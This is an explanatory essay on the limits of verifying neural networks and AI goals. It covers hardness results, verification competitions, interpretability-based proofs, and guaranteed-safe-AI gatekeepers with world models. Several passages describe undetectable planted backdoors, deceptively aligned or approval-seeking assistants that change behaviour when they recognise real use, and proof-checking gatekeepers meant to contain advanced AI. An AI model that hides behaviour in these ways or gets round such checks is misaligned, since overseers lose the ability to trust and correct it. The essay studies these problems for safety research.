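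The difficulty comes from the number of possible patterns of zero and nonzero outputs among the units. Once a certifier fixes a pattern, the network reduces to a linear formula, and looking for a bad input is routine. But 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$. An adversary can build a network that misbehaves only when its input solves a certain logic puzzle. To certify that network, a certifier must show that the puzzle has no solution. This network is a finite version of the program that simulates $M$ and then opens the safe.

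*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), also a preprint, similarly proves that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which roughly means it is as hard as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution. The abstract goes much further and describes alignment as resting on "a fundamental logical contradiction", but hardness doesn't imply a contradiction. For example, delivery drivers find good routes even though proving that no shorter route exists is also coNP-complete.

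Agarwal's preprint combines the hardness of verifying ReLU networks with Rice's theorem to argue that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. For the properties Katz and colleagues studied, this follows if NP-complete problems have no fast solution. But Agarwal extends the claim to every non-trivial property, which is too broad. For example, whether a network outputs 1 when every input is zero is a non-trivial semantic property, and a certifier can check it by running the network once.

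A further theorem in the preprint is supposed to hold however powerful computers become. Like Santos-Grueiro's theorem about tests, it relies on the fact that finitely many queries can't distinguish a good network from one that behaves badly only on inputs that weren't queried. A sound verifier therefore can't certify either. This argument assumes that the verifier has access only to the network's outputs, although Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the network itself. In the preprint's main example, a system outputs 1 for numbers above a threshold $\theta$, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Querying the system may not distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but a verifier that can read $\theta$ only has to compare it with 0.05.

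In Agarwal's experiment, a verifier used access to the weights of a network with 32 hidden units to prove that the output was at least 0.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs in a square covering 49% of the region of interest. It was inconclusive on squares covering 64% or more. So certificates do exist, despite the paper's title, but probably no fast verifier can certify every system that has the required property.

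Language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025; International Conference on Learning Representations 2026) proves that deciding whether two transformers of a certain class are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the transformers. This result is stronger than NP-completeness, because EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. The paper also shows that a small transformer can describe a very complicated pattern. Transformers can be doubly exponentially more compact than automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states. Doubly exponential means growing like $2^{2^n}$, which is already about $10^{308}$ when $n$ is 10.

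The transformers in this theorem use unique hard attention, where each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. Real transformers spread their attention over many positions, although *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends the simplification, partly because researchers often find that real transformers concentrate their attention on very few. Bergsträßer and colleagues also mention a 2026 result that verification is undecidable for transformers with the usual soft attention and unlimited precision. Deployed models have soft attention and limited precision, so neither result describes them. Bergsträßer and colleagues present verifying transformers in practice as a challenge for researchers, despite the bad worst case.

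For systems that act repeatedly, the number of steps can matter more than the width of the network. The preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks with at most four units in each layer. Each output becomes the network's next input, and the certifier wants to know whether any starting point in one region ever leads to a forbidden region.

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
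|---|---|
| No larger than the description of the problem | NP-complete |
| May be exponentially larger than the description | NEXP-complete, so provably beyond any polynomial-time method |
| No limit | Undecidable |

These networks can simulate any computer program because they store its entire memory in the digits of a few numbers. Each 0 in memory becomes the digit 1 in base 4, and each 1 becomes the digit 3, so the memory "01" becomes $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{3}{16} = 0.4375$. Each cell takes two bits, so a computer that keeps 53 significant bits could store only about 26 cells in each number, and the undecidability doesn't apply to real hardware. The NP-completeness is more robust. Bournez and colleagues prove that with six units per layer, and a limit on the number of steps no larger than the size of the description, the problem stays NP-complete for common smooth networks even if the verifier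 has a margin of error.

These are all worst-case results, as Großmann says. They show that a sound and complete verifier will struggle with some networks, but not that it will struggle with the network a company wants to deploy. Großmann thinks worst-case analysis is still appropriate for general guarantees, because these must hold in rare and difficult cases. But a difficult case could be an unusual input or an unusual network. A guarantee about one network must cover its most unusual inputs, but the certifier doesn't need a method that works on every network. However, nobody has shown that large trained networks are easy to verify.

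### Planted behaviour

A certifier has less reason to expect a network to be easy to verify if whoever trained it had something to hide. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, FOCS 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by certain inputs, that no efficient method can detect. This is possible in any model if investigators can only query it, and for certain learning methods even if they have all the weights and training data. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

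For those learning methods, the theorem is more limiting than NP-completeness, which might affect only a few strange networks. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier certified one in ten honestly trained models as free of backdoors. Since it would never certify a backdoored model, its verdicts would help distinguish honestly trained models from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The verifier would therefore have to return "unknown" for practically every honestly trained model as well.

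Goldwasser and colleagues' result is about deliberately sabotaged classifiers, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable goals. In the version where investigators can see everything, the dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers that the method uses. A certifier could prevent this tampering by supplying the random numbers and making sure that the trainer used them, even though inspecting the finished model would not detect it.

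### Designing systems for verification

Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, answers people who cite the halting problem by saying that nobody needs to verify general software, because people can design their systems to be verifiable. Ordinary practice supports him, since engineers who want a proof can write simpler code and don't have to write a program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture. Melo and colleagues draw the same lesson from Rice's theorem, and propose starting with components that have proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Pérez-Acle describes a formal counterpart, in which a gatekeeper who doesn't have to admit every safe program can use a checkable list, provided that the list includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that the gatekeeper must refuse.

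This seems to answer the undecidability theorems completely for software that people write, but not for trained systems. A programmer can write a loop with a particular invariant in mind, while a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of parameters to improve a score. Unless the score also rewards being easy to verify, there is no reason to expect the resulting system to have a manageable proof.

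Design can still guarantee some properties of a trained network. Melo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat. Its last step can force the output to lie between 0 and 1, whatever parameters training produces. But this kind of design doesn't guarantee that the classifier gives high probabilities to pictures of cats, because that depends on the parameters.

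Whether a network has a benign goal depends on its parameters, as does whether it recognises cats. An architecture can keep a network's output between 0 and 1 whatever the parameters are, but guaranteeing a benign goal in the same way would require an architecture in which no choice of parameters produces a harmful goal. Ordinary architectures don't have this property. Suppose a network's last layer scores each possible action, and the system takes the action with the highest score. Multiplying all the parameters in that layer by −1 reverses the ranking, so the system now takes the action it previously ranked last. If the architecture can represent an assistant that protects customers, it can therefore also represent one that always takes the action the first assistant would rank last.

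Omohundro's aims are narrower than this. When a critic asked whether he hoped to prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, for example with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak signals. His reply to the halting problem works well for such software and hardware because people design them.

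A developer could extend the reply to trained systems by training many networks and deploying only one that a sound verifier had certified. Neither Rice's theorem nor the worst-case results would rule this out, because the verifier could answer "unknown" for all the others. The plan would depend on whether verifiers can handle networks large enough to be useful, and on whether the property they certify matters.

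## What has been proved about trained neural networks

Researchers have built verifiers for trained networks and compare them in an annual competition. The best can prove or disprove some properties of networks with more than a hundred million parameters. But these properties concern outputs, usually for inputs close to a chosen input, and none of them concerns a goal.

### A network with two hidden units

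Two techniques do most of the work, and a tiny network is enough to show both. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2,$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose a certifier wants to prove that $y$ is never negative. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can try them all.

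Bound propagation computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. Since $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so does $h_1$. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. So $y$ is at least $0 - 1 = -1$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$, which doesn't prove the property. The lower bound combines $h_1 = 0$, which happens only when both inputs are 0, with $h_2 = 1$, which happens only when $x_1$ is 1. No input produces both values, but the intervals don't record that the two units share their inputs.

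Modern verifiers keep some of this information by using linear formulas as bounds. When $z$ is between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never more than $(z+1)/2$. The sum inside $h_1$ is never negative, so $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2$. Therefore

$$y \ge x_1 + x_2 - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1 + 3x_2 - 1}{2} \ge -\frac12.$$

This is closer to 0 but still not enough.

Splitting into two cases completes the proof. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and $y = 2x_2$. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 + x_2$. In both cases, $y$ cannot be negative.

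For a ReLU network, enough splitting always gives an answer, though 300 units can need up to $2^{300}$ cases. In practice, verifiers split on one unit, recompute the bounds in each half, and split again only where the bounds are still inconclusive. In the example, the verifier doesn't need to split on $h_1$, because the bounds already show which case it is in.

### From days to seconds

The best-known early success was *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The existing design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers were considering replacing the table with 45 networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores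 five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The proofs took just under eight hours in total. Proving another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four. Those 41 proofs needed about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than $2^{300}$. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the bounds fixed all the others.

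A third property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away, was violated by 35 networks. The violations turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification.

The same networks and properties now form a 186-question benchmark in the annual verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a time limit of 116 seconds per question. The published totals imply that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, answered all 186, including those that Katz and colleagues could not answer. It took about two seconds on each of the first few questions listed. The program combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors.

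The competition has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, compared with 11 teams and 24 benchmarks a year later. In 2026 the winner settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Here are some of its results:

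| Task | Parameters in each network | Inputs that each question covers | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits (2 to 6 dimensions) | 12 of 12 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | A box around reworded versions of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
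| Recognising objects in photographs | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Recognising objects with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | One small image, with slight changes to every pixel | 123 of 200 |

The largest network in the table has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an aircraft network, but each of its 18 questions is about a single photograph. A proof that the network still recognises a dog when the pixels change slightly doesn't cover a photograph of the same dog from behind. The questions that cover every state of a system are about networks with at most a few thousand parameters and six inputs. A guarantee for a general-purpose assistant would have to cover both a very large network and a very large set of inputs.

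The sentence classifiers are the closest of these to the concerns of AI safety. One dataset contains people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network classifies. For each test, the benchmark's designers reworded a sentence in various ways without changing its meaning and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier then had to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. These proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new wording could give a point outside the box.

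Many networks, then, fail because they lack the property, not because the verifier is too weak. Developers can train networks to do better. Another benchmark includes networks trained with a method that rewards provable robustness. One correctly classifies 83.5% of test images into ten kinds, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it still gets 66.0% right after any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. Another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, gets 57.2% right, and provably gets 35.5% right after such changes. Ordinary networks get well over 90% of these images right, so training for provable robustness considerably reduces accuracy.

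### Whether the verifiers are right

Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, or that lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from an unfinished program with a bug in its output, but the winner also had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

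If a program reports a violation, the competition's organisers can check it by running the network on the input the program supplies. If it reports a proof, they normally have nothing to check, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another program finds a counterexample. On the small transformers, for instance, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the overall winner reported proofs for 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but the designers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed nearly all the cases in which they could find a counterexample.

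Some newer benchmarks have answers that the organisers know in advance, or contain counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. Ladner and colleagues' long-term aim is for every verifier to output a full proof that a proof checker could confirm.

A proof about a network may also fail to hold when the network runs on a computer, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic to save time, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples very slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one program could correctly prove a property while another earned points for refuting it. The 2026 rules require the input to be strictly within the limits, but an output very near the boundary can still fall on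 either side, depending on how the computer rounds.

### Language models

The small transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because attention is so difficult to verify. For actual language models, researchers have had to settle for either a weaker proof or a weaker claim.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the whole model but weakens the proof. It tries to certify that GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens) would choose the same next token after any small change to the numbers that represent the prompt. For one size of change, the method certified 40% of the prompts. However, it estimates part of the possible error from samples and then doubles the estimate to be safe. Multiplying by 1.5 instead raised the figure to 54%, but some certificates were wrong. Doubling removed these errors in all 450 test cases. This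 is encouraging evidence, but a sound verifier would need a proof that doubling is always enough.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) keeps the proof strict but changes the model. It replaces one mechanism inside GPT-2 with a short symbolic program, adjusts the model around it, and then verifies several properties of the new mechanism over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this doesn't verify the unmodified GPT-2. This may be a useful way to build models, with developers finding out what a part does and replacing it with a simpler part that does the same. So far it has been done for one small mechanism in a model from 2019.

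Neither result comes close to certifying a conversation. An assistant's reply may contain hundreds of tokens, each becoming part of the input for the next, and the user's next message may not be close to any prompt the certifier checked.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but doesn't require understanding what the network is doing. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove more by understanding the network first. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights, an algorithm that people can follow. Gross and colleagues wanted to use that algorithm to write a short proof about all of a network's inputs, not only those near a chosen one.

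Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough for a computer to run each network on all of them and find its true accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks.

The networks all work by giving more attention to larger numbers and then copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the sequence 10, 12, 40, 43, the networks give 43 about 40 times as much attention as 40.

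Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and computes a figure. The other is a mathematical argument that this figure can't be higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken account of the mechanism therefore makes the proved figure low, but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies for such proofs, which include these:

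| Strategy | Operations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together and assume the worst about them | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

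The second strategy uses the way attention averages its inputs. Take the sequence 7, 30, 12, 9. If the network is right on every sequence made from 30, 9 and 7 in which 30 is the largest number and 9 comes last, and on every such sequence with 12 in place of 7, then it must be right on the original. This avoids running the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The third strategy uses the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so it is usually safe to assume the worst case for their contribution.

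Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. The count was about $2^{30}$ for the proof that runs every sequence, $2^{14}$ for the second strategy, and between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$ for the shorter proofs. The accuracy of the explanation also mattered. Many of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, and they gave better figures for networks where this was closer to true. Gross and colleagues call these links suggestive, which seems right given that they studied one toy task.

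The figures are also averages. An accuracy of at least 95.3% allows mistakes on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences and doesn't identify them, so it would be a poor guarantee against a rare disaster.

The biggest obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. To shorten the proofs further, Gross and colleagues replaced several of the network's matrices with simpler approximations. Each approximation was good, but a proof has to cover the worst possible combination of the leftover errors, so the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Some of these proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, too low to be useful.

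For example, if a hundred errors of 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel and their total is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and the total is 1. This gap can multiply from layer to layer, and these networks had only one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network cancel. If so, understanding the mechanism perfectly wouldn't be enough to give a short proof, because the proof also has to deal with everything that isn't part of the mechanism.

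### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic arguments as a possible answer to accumulating errors. Instead of assuming the worst case, these structured estimates treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out this "presumption of independence" in a 2022 paper. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, studies heuristic arguments. For the hundred small errors, a heuristic argument would give a typical total of 0.1 instead of the worst-case total of 1.

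Suppose a network produces a catastrophic output only when two of its units are active together, and each unit is active on one input in 1,000.

- A proof that knows only these facts must allow for the two units always being active together, so the best limit it can give is 1 in 1,000.
- Random sampling of 10,000 inputs will probably find no catastrophe at all.
- A heuristic argument that knows of no connection between the units gives an estimate of 1 in a million.

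If somebody later discovers that both units respond to the same feature of the input, the estimate will rise, perhaps almost to 1 in 1,000. The main difference between a heuristic estimate and a valid proof about a model is that new information can completely change the estimate but can't overturn the proof.

According to 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of ARC's own account, ARC has had a more specific aim since 2025. It wants to estimate properties of a network's outputs, especially the probability of a catastrophe, more efficiently than random sampling can. This would help with adversarial training, in which a detector flags catastrophic outputs and developers train the network to produce fewer of them. A catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion per task would hardly ever show up in tests, but at ten million tasks a day it would happen about once every 100 days.

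The aim is a good one because it is easy to tell whether somebody has achieved it, but it is not yet a method for certifying large models. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the wider agenda "an ambitious bet". An estimate that assumes independence could also miss the connections that matter most, such as a backdoor that a dishonest trainer has hidden. The estimate is of how often the detector would flag an output, so it would be a sort of behavioural bound without the proof.

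### Which activations would be a goal?

Even if all this work succeeds, a certifier will need to know which statement about a network's activations (the numbers its units produce) means that the network has a benign goal.

The two-unit network shows the problem because its workings are fully known. Its output is $y = x_2 + \min(x_1, x_2)$. Suppose a system uses this network to score its options and picks the highest-scoring one. It always prefers more of $x_2$, and it prefers more of $x_1$ only until $x_1$ reaches $x_2$. This looks like the goal of a careful assistant if $x_2$ measures how well an option protects customers and $x_1$ measures how quickly it gets the work done, but the same theorem describes a system that helps a thief if $x_2$ measures how much the thief would gain. In a large network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would themselves be activations, and someone would have to establish what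 they represent.

A certifier can easily check what an activation represents in the networks that find the largest number. Their inputs are numbers by definition, and anybody can check all 64 to see whether attention increases with size. But nobody has a list of every situation in which a customer is protected, so a certifier can't check an activation against "protection" in the same way.

Interpretability researchers can connect a network's activations with meanings by training a simple classifier, or probe, to read some fact from them, as in the work on whether models can tell that they are being tested. But a probe that reads how well protected customers are isn't enough to show that the network has the goal of protecting them, because a thief would also keep track of which customers are badly protected.

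A better proposal would also require the network to use the information in the right direction, so that raising the activation for "protects the customer" makes it more likely to choose an action. Researchers can test this by changing the activation and watching what the network does. For a small enough network, a verifier might be able to prove it. But the tank controller meets a similar condition whatever its owner installed it for, and so would an assistant that protects customers only to win approval.

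Ward and colleagues' definition of intention distinguishes some of these cases, but applying it requires specifying which activations are beliefs, which are utilities, and how the network combines them to make a choice. None of the verification work described above does this, and its methods don't require it.

Compact proofs could help to compare explanations of how a network's parts cause its behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these proofs as a way to grade any such explanation: a good one gives a tight bound and a short proof. Suppose somebody claims that one part of an assistant predicts the consequences of each action, another scores them, and a third picks the action with the highest score. If this claim led to a short proof of a tight bound, that would be strong evidence that the network works that way. But the proof wouldn't show what the score measures. It also wouldn't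 rule out a planner that has the opposite goal and picks the action that serves it worst, because that planner would make the same choices by essentially the same arithmetic.

ARC hopes to avoid having to define a goal in some cases. 4o4-ai's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* summarises a programme that connects heuristic explanations with "mechanism distinction", which roughly means telling whether a network produced an output for its usual reason or for a different one. A certifier could collect cases in which the assistant behaved well, and have the system raise an alarm whenever a different mechanism produced the assistant's behaviour. This might catch an assistant that switches to another mode when it recognises real use. It wouldn't catch one that had been seeking approval all along, because it would still be acting for its usual reason when approval and honesty conflicted.

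*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* critically describes a further hope, that a good enough explanation of a network's behaviour would reveal deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only as a means to some other end. Deceptive alignment involves intentional deception by definition, so the intention ought to appear somewhere in the explanation. However, the plan is to find explanations by automatic search, much as training finds networks, and they would have to include countless brute facts, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". An explanation of a large model might be far too long for anybody to read. A program would then have to search it for the intention, and its programmer would need an exact definition of what to look for.

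## Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier checks the system's actions, or the plans it proposes, against a mathematical model of its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. The guarantee limits the system's effects, and its advocates don't claim that it certifies motives. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach is not concerned with changing an advanced AI's "goals or intentions or thoughts". It aims to contain such an AI securely while letting people get useful information from it.

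### The three components

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition has three conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by deliberating together.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
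- The world model covers every potential future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of allowing too many possibilities.

The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on a probability, or an estimate that would converge on a correct limit with enough computation. Formally, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. If the set has one member, the uncertainty is ordinary, like the chance of rain. If it has several, the uncertainty is "Knightian", meaning nobody can justify choosing one distribution over the others.

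The third condition is very demanding. The model of the water tank would fail it if anybody could replace the pipe.

Each component comes in grades, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
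| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | An automated search for failures, using outputs only |
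| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal states too |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
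| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But even a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator applies to the real world only as far as the simulator is accurate. The top grade of world model is no model, which suits properties that don't depend on the surroundings, such as the tank controller never opening the valve at a reading of 8 or more. A developer can also mix grades, for example by modelling sensors strictly and people more loosely.

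One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept sequences that are useful for health. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The AI system is a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether each sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit.

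### Where the world model would come from

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro propose basing world models on the laws of physics. Nobody could compute a full simulation of anything large from those laws, so they would build the models in layers, as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. They would build machines in a similar way, from sensors, memory and processors that each have their own proof. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

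Commenting on Ammann's post, Omohundro explains how the proofs would control a powerful AI. The AI can run any computation, but it must produce a solution to a problem and a proof that the solution meets the specification. A simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof, and the solution takes effect only if the proof passes.

Another option is to replace the neural network with code that can be verified. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated method analyzed a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code that did the same thing. A verification tool then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He also suggests making it illegal to have AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

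Yoshua Bengio proposes learning the world model from data. A network would estimate how probable different theories of the world are and use them to predict the consequences of an action. It would answer questions without pursuing plans of its own. Suppose the data make one theory 99% probable and another 1% probable. The first theory implies that a new drug is harmless, and the second implies that it has a 50% chance of causing serious harm. Weighting each theory by its probability gives a risk of 0.5%. A regulator who requires the drug to be safe under every theory that the data have not ruled out must allow for a 50% risk.

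Dalrymple and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the correct probabilities as the network gets larger or trains for longer. But the correct probabilities are of limited use if the true theory isn't among those the network can represent. The framework also provides no proof that the network is a pure predictor. That claim concerns the network's goals, or its lack of them, so proving it would face the same obstacles as proving any other claim about goals.

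### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that nobody should deploy powerful AI without a gatekeeper.

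The plan has changed a good deal. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team to develop the programme's machine-learning side because it would more likely than not have chosen nobody. It expected many of the necessary capabilities to come soon by default. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann says that AI had progressed faster than expected, so the programme redirected £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools with which AI agents can write and check proofs. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

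ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces eight new projects, funded with £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. The aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. This seems a sensible use of the money, but the original plan was closer to a guarantee about an advanced AI's own conduct than a proof that an operating system has no security holes would be.

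### How small errors add up

A proof about a world model says something about the real world only if the model is accurate, and small errors matter more the longer the system runs. Total variation is a standard measure of error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that in every state, and for every action, the model's distribution for the next step is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Then over $T$ steps

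$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(\text{violation}) \le \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(\text{violation}) + T\varepsilon.$$

This follows from comparing a run of the real system with a run of the model. Their distributions overlap so much that we can pair the random outcomes to make the two runs agree at each step with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, provided they have agreed so far. The probability that the runs ever differ within $T$ steps is then at most $T\varepsilon$. If they never differ, a violation happens in both or in neither.

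Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, so the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 1 in 100,000. A verifier proves that, in the model, the risk of a violation over the whole run is at most $10^{-6}$.

| Steps | Proved risk in the model | Allowance for model error | Limit on the real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
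| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | none |

At 1,000 steps, the upper bound on the real risk is about ten thousand times the figure in the proof. At 100,000 steps, the bound is above 1, so it rules out no level of risk. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes and 100,000 in less than three hours.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a slightly sharper formula in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, given no earlier errors, then a policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 100,000 steps, the formula gives 0.37, which still allows up to a 63% chance of a violation.

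Keeping the allowance for model error down to $10^{-6}$ over 100,000 steps would require an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-11}$, which testing can hardly establish. If an event never happens in $n$ independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about $3/n$. Getting that bound down to $10^{-11}$ would take about 300 billion trials for a single event in a single state.

These are worst-case figures, and a certifier can do much better with a model that avoids precise predictions. The tank model allows people to use any amount of water, so it can't be wrong about how much they use. Ammann calls such a model a "sound overapproximation". For instance, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows exactly what the temperature will be.

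If reality always stays within what the model allows, the proof holds for any number of steps. If the chance of leaving the model is up to $\varepsilon$ per step, the guarantee must again allow for a failure probability of up to $T\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps. A more permissive model makes leaving it less likely, but may make the proof impossible. The tank controller, for example, is provably safe if the model allows inflows of up to 3 units per step, but not if it allows 4.

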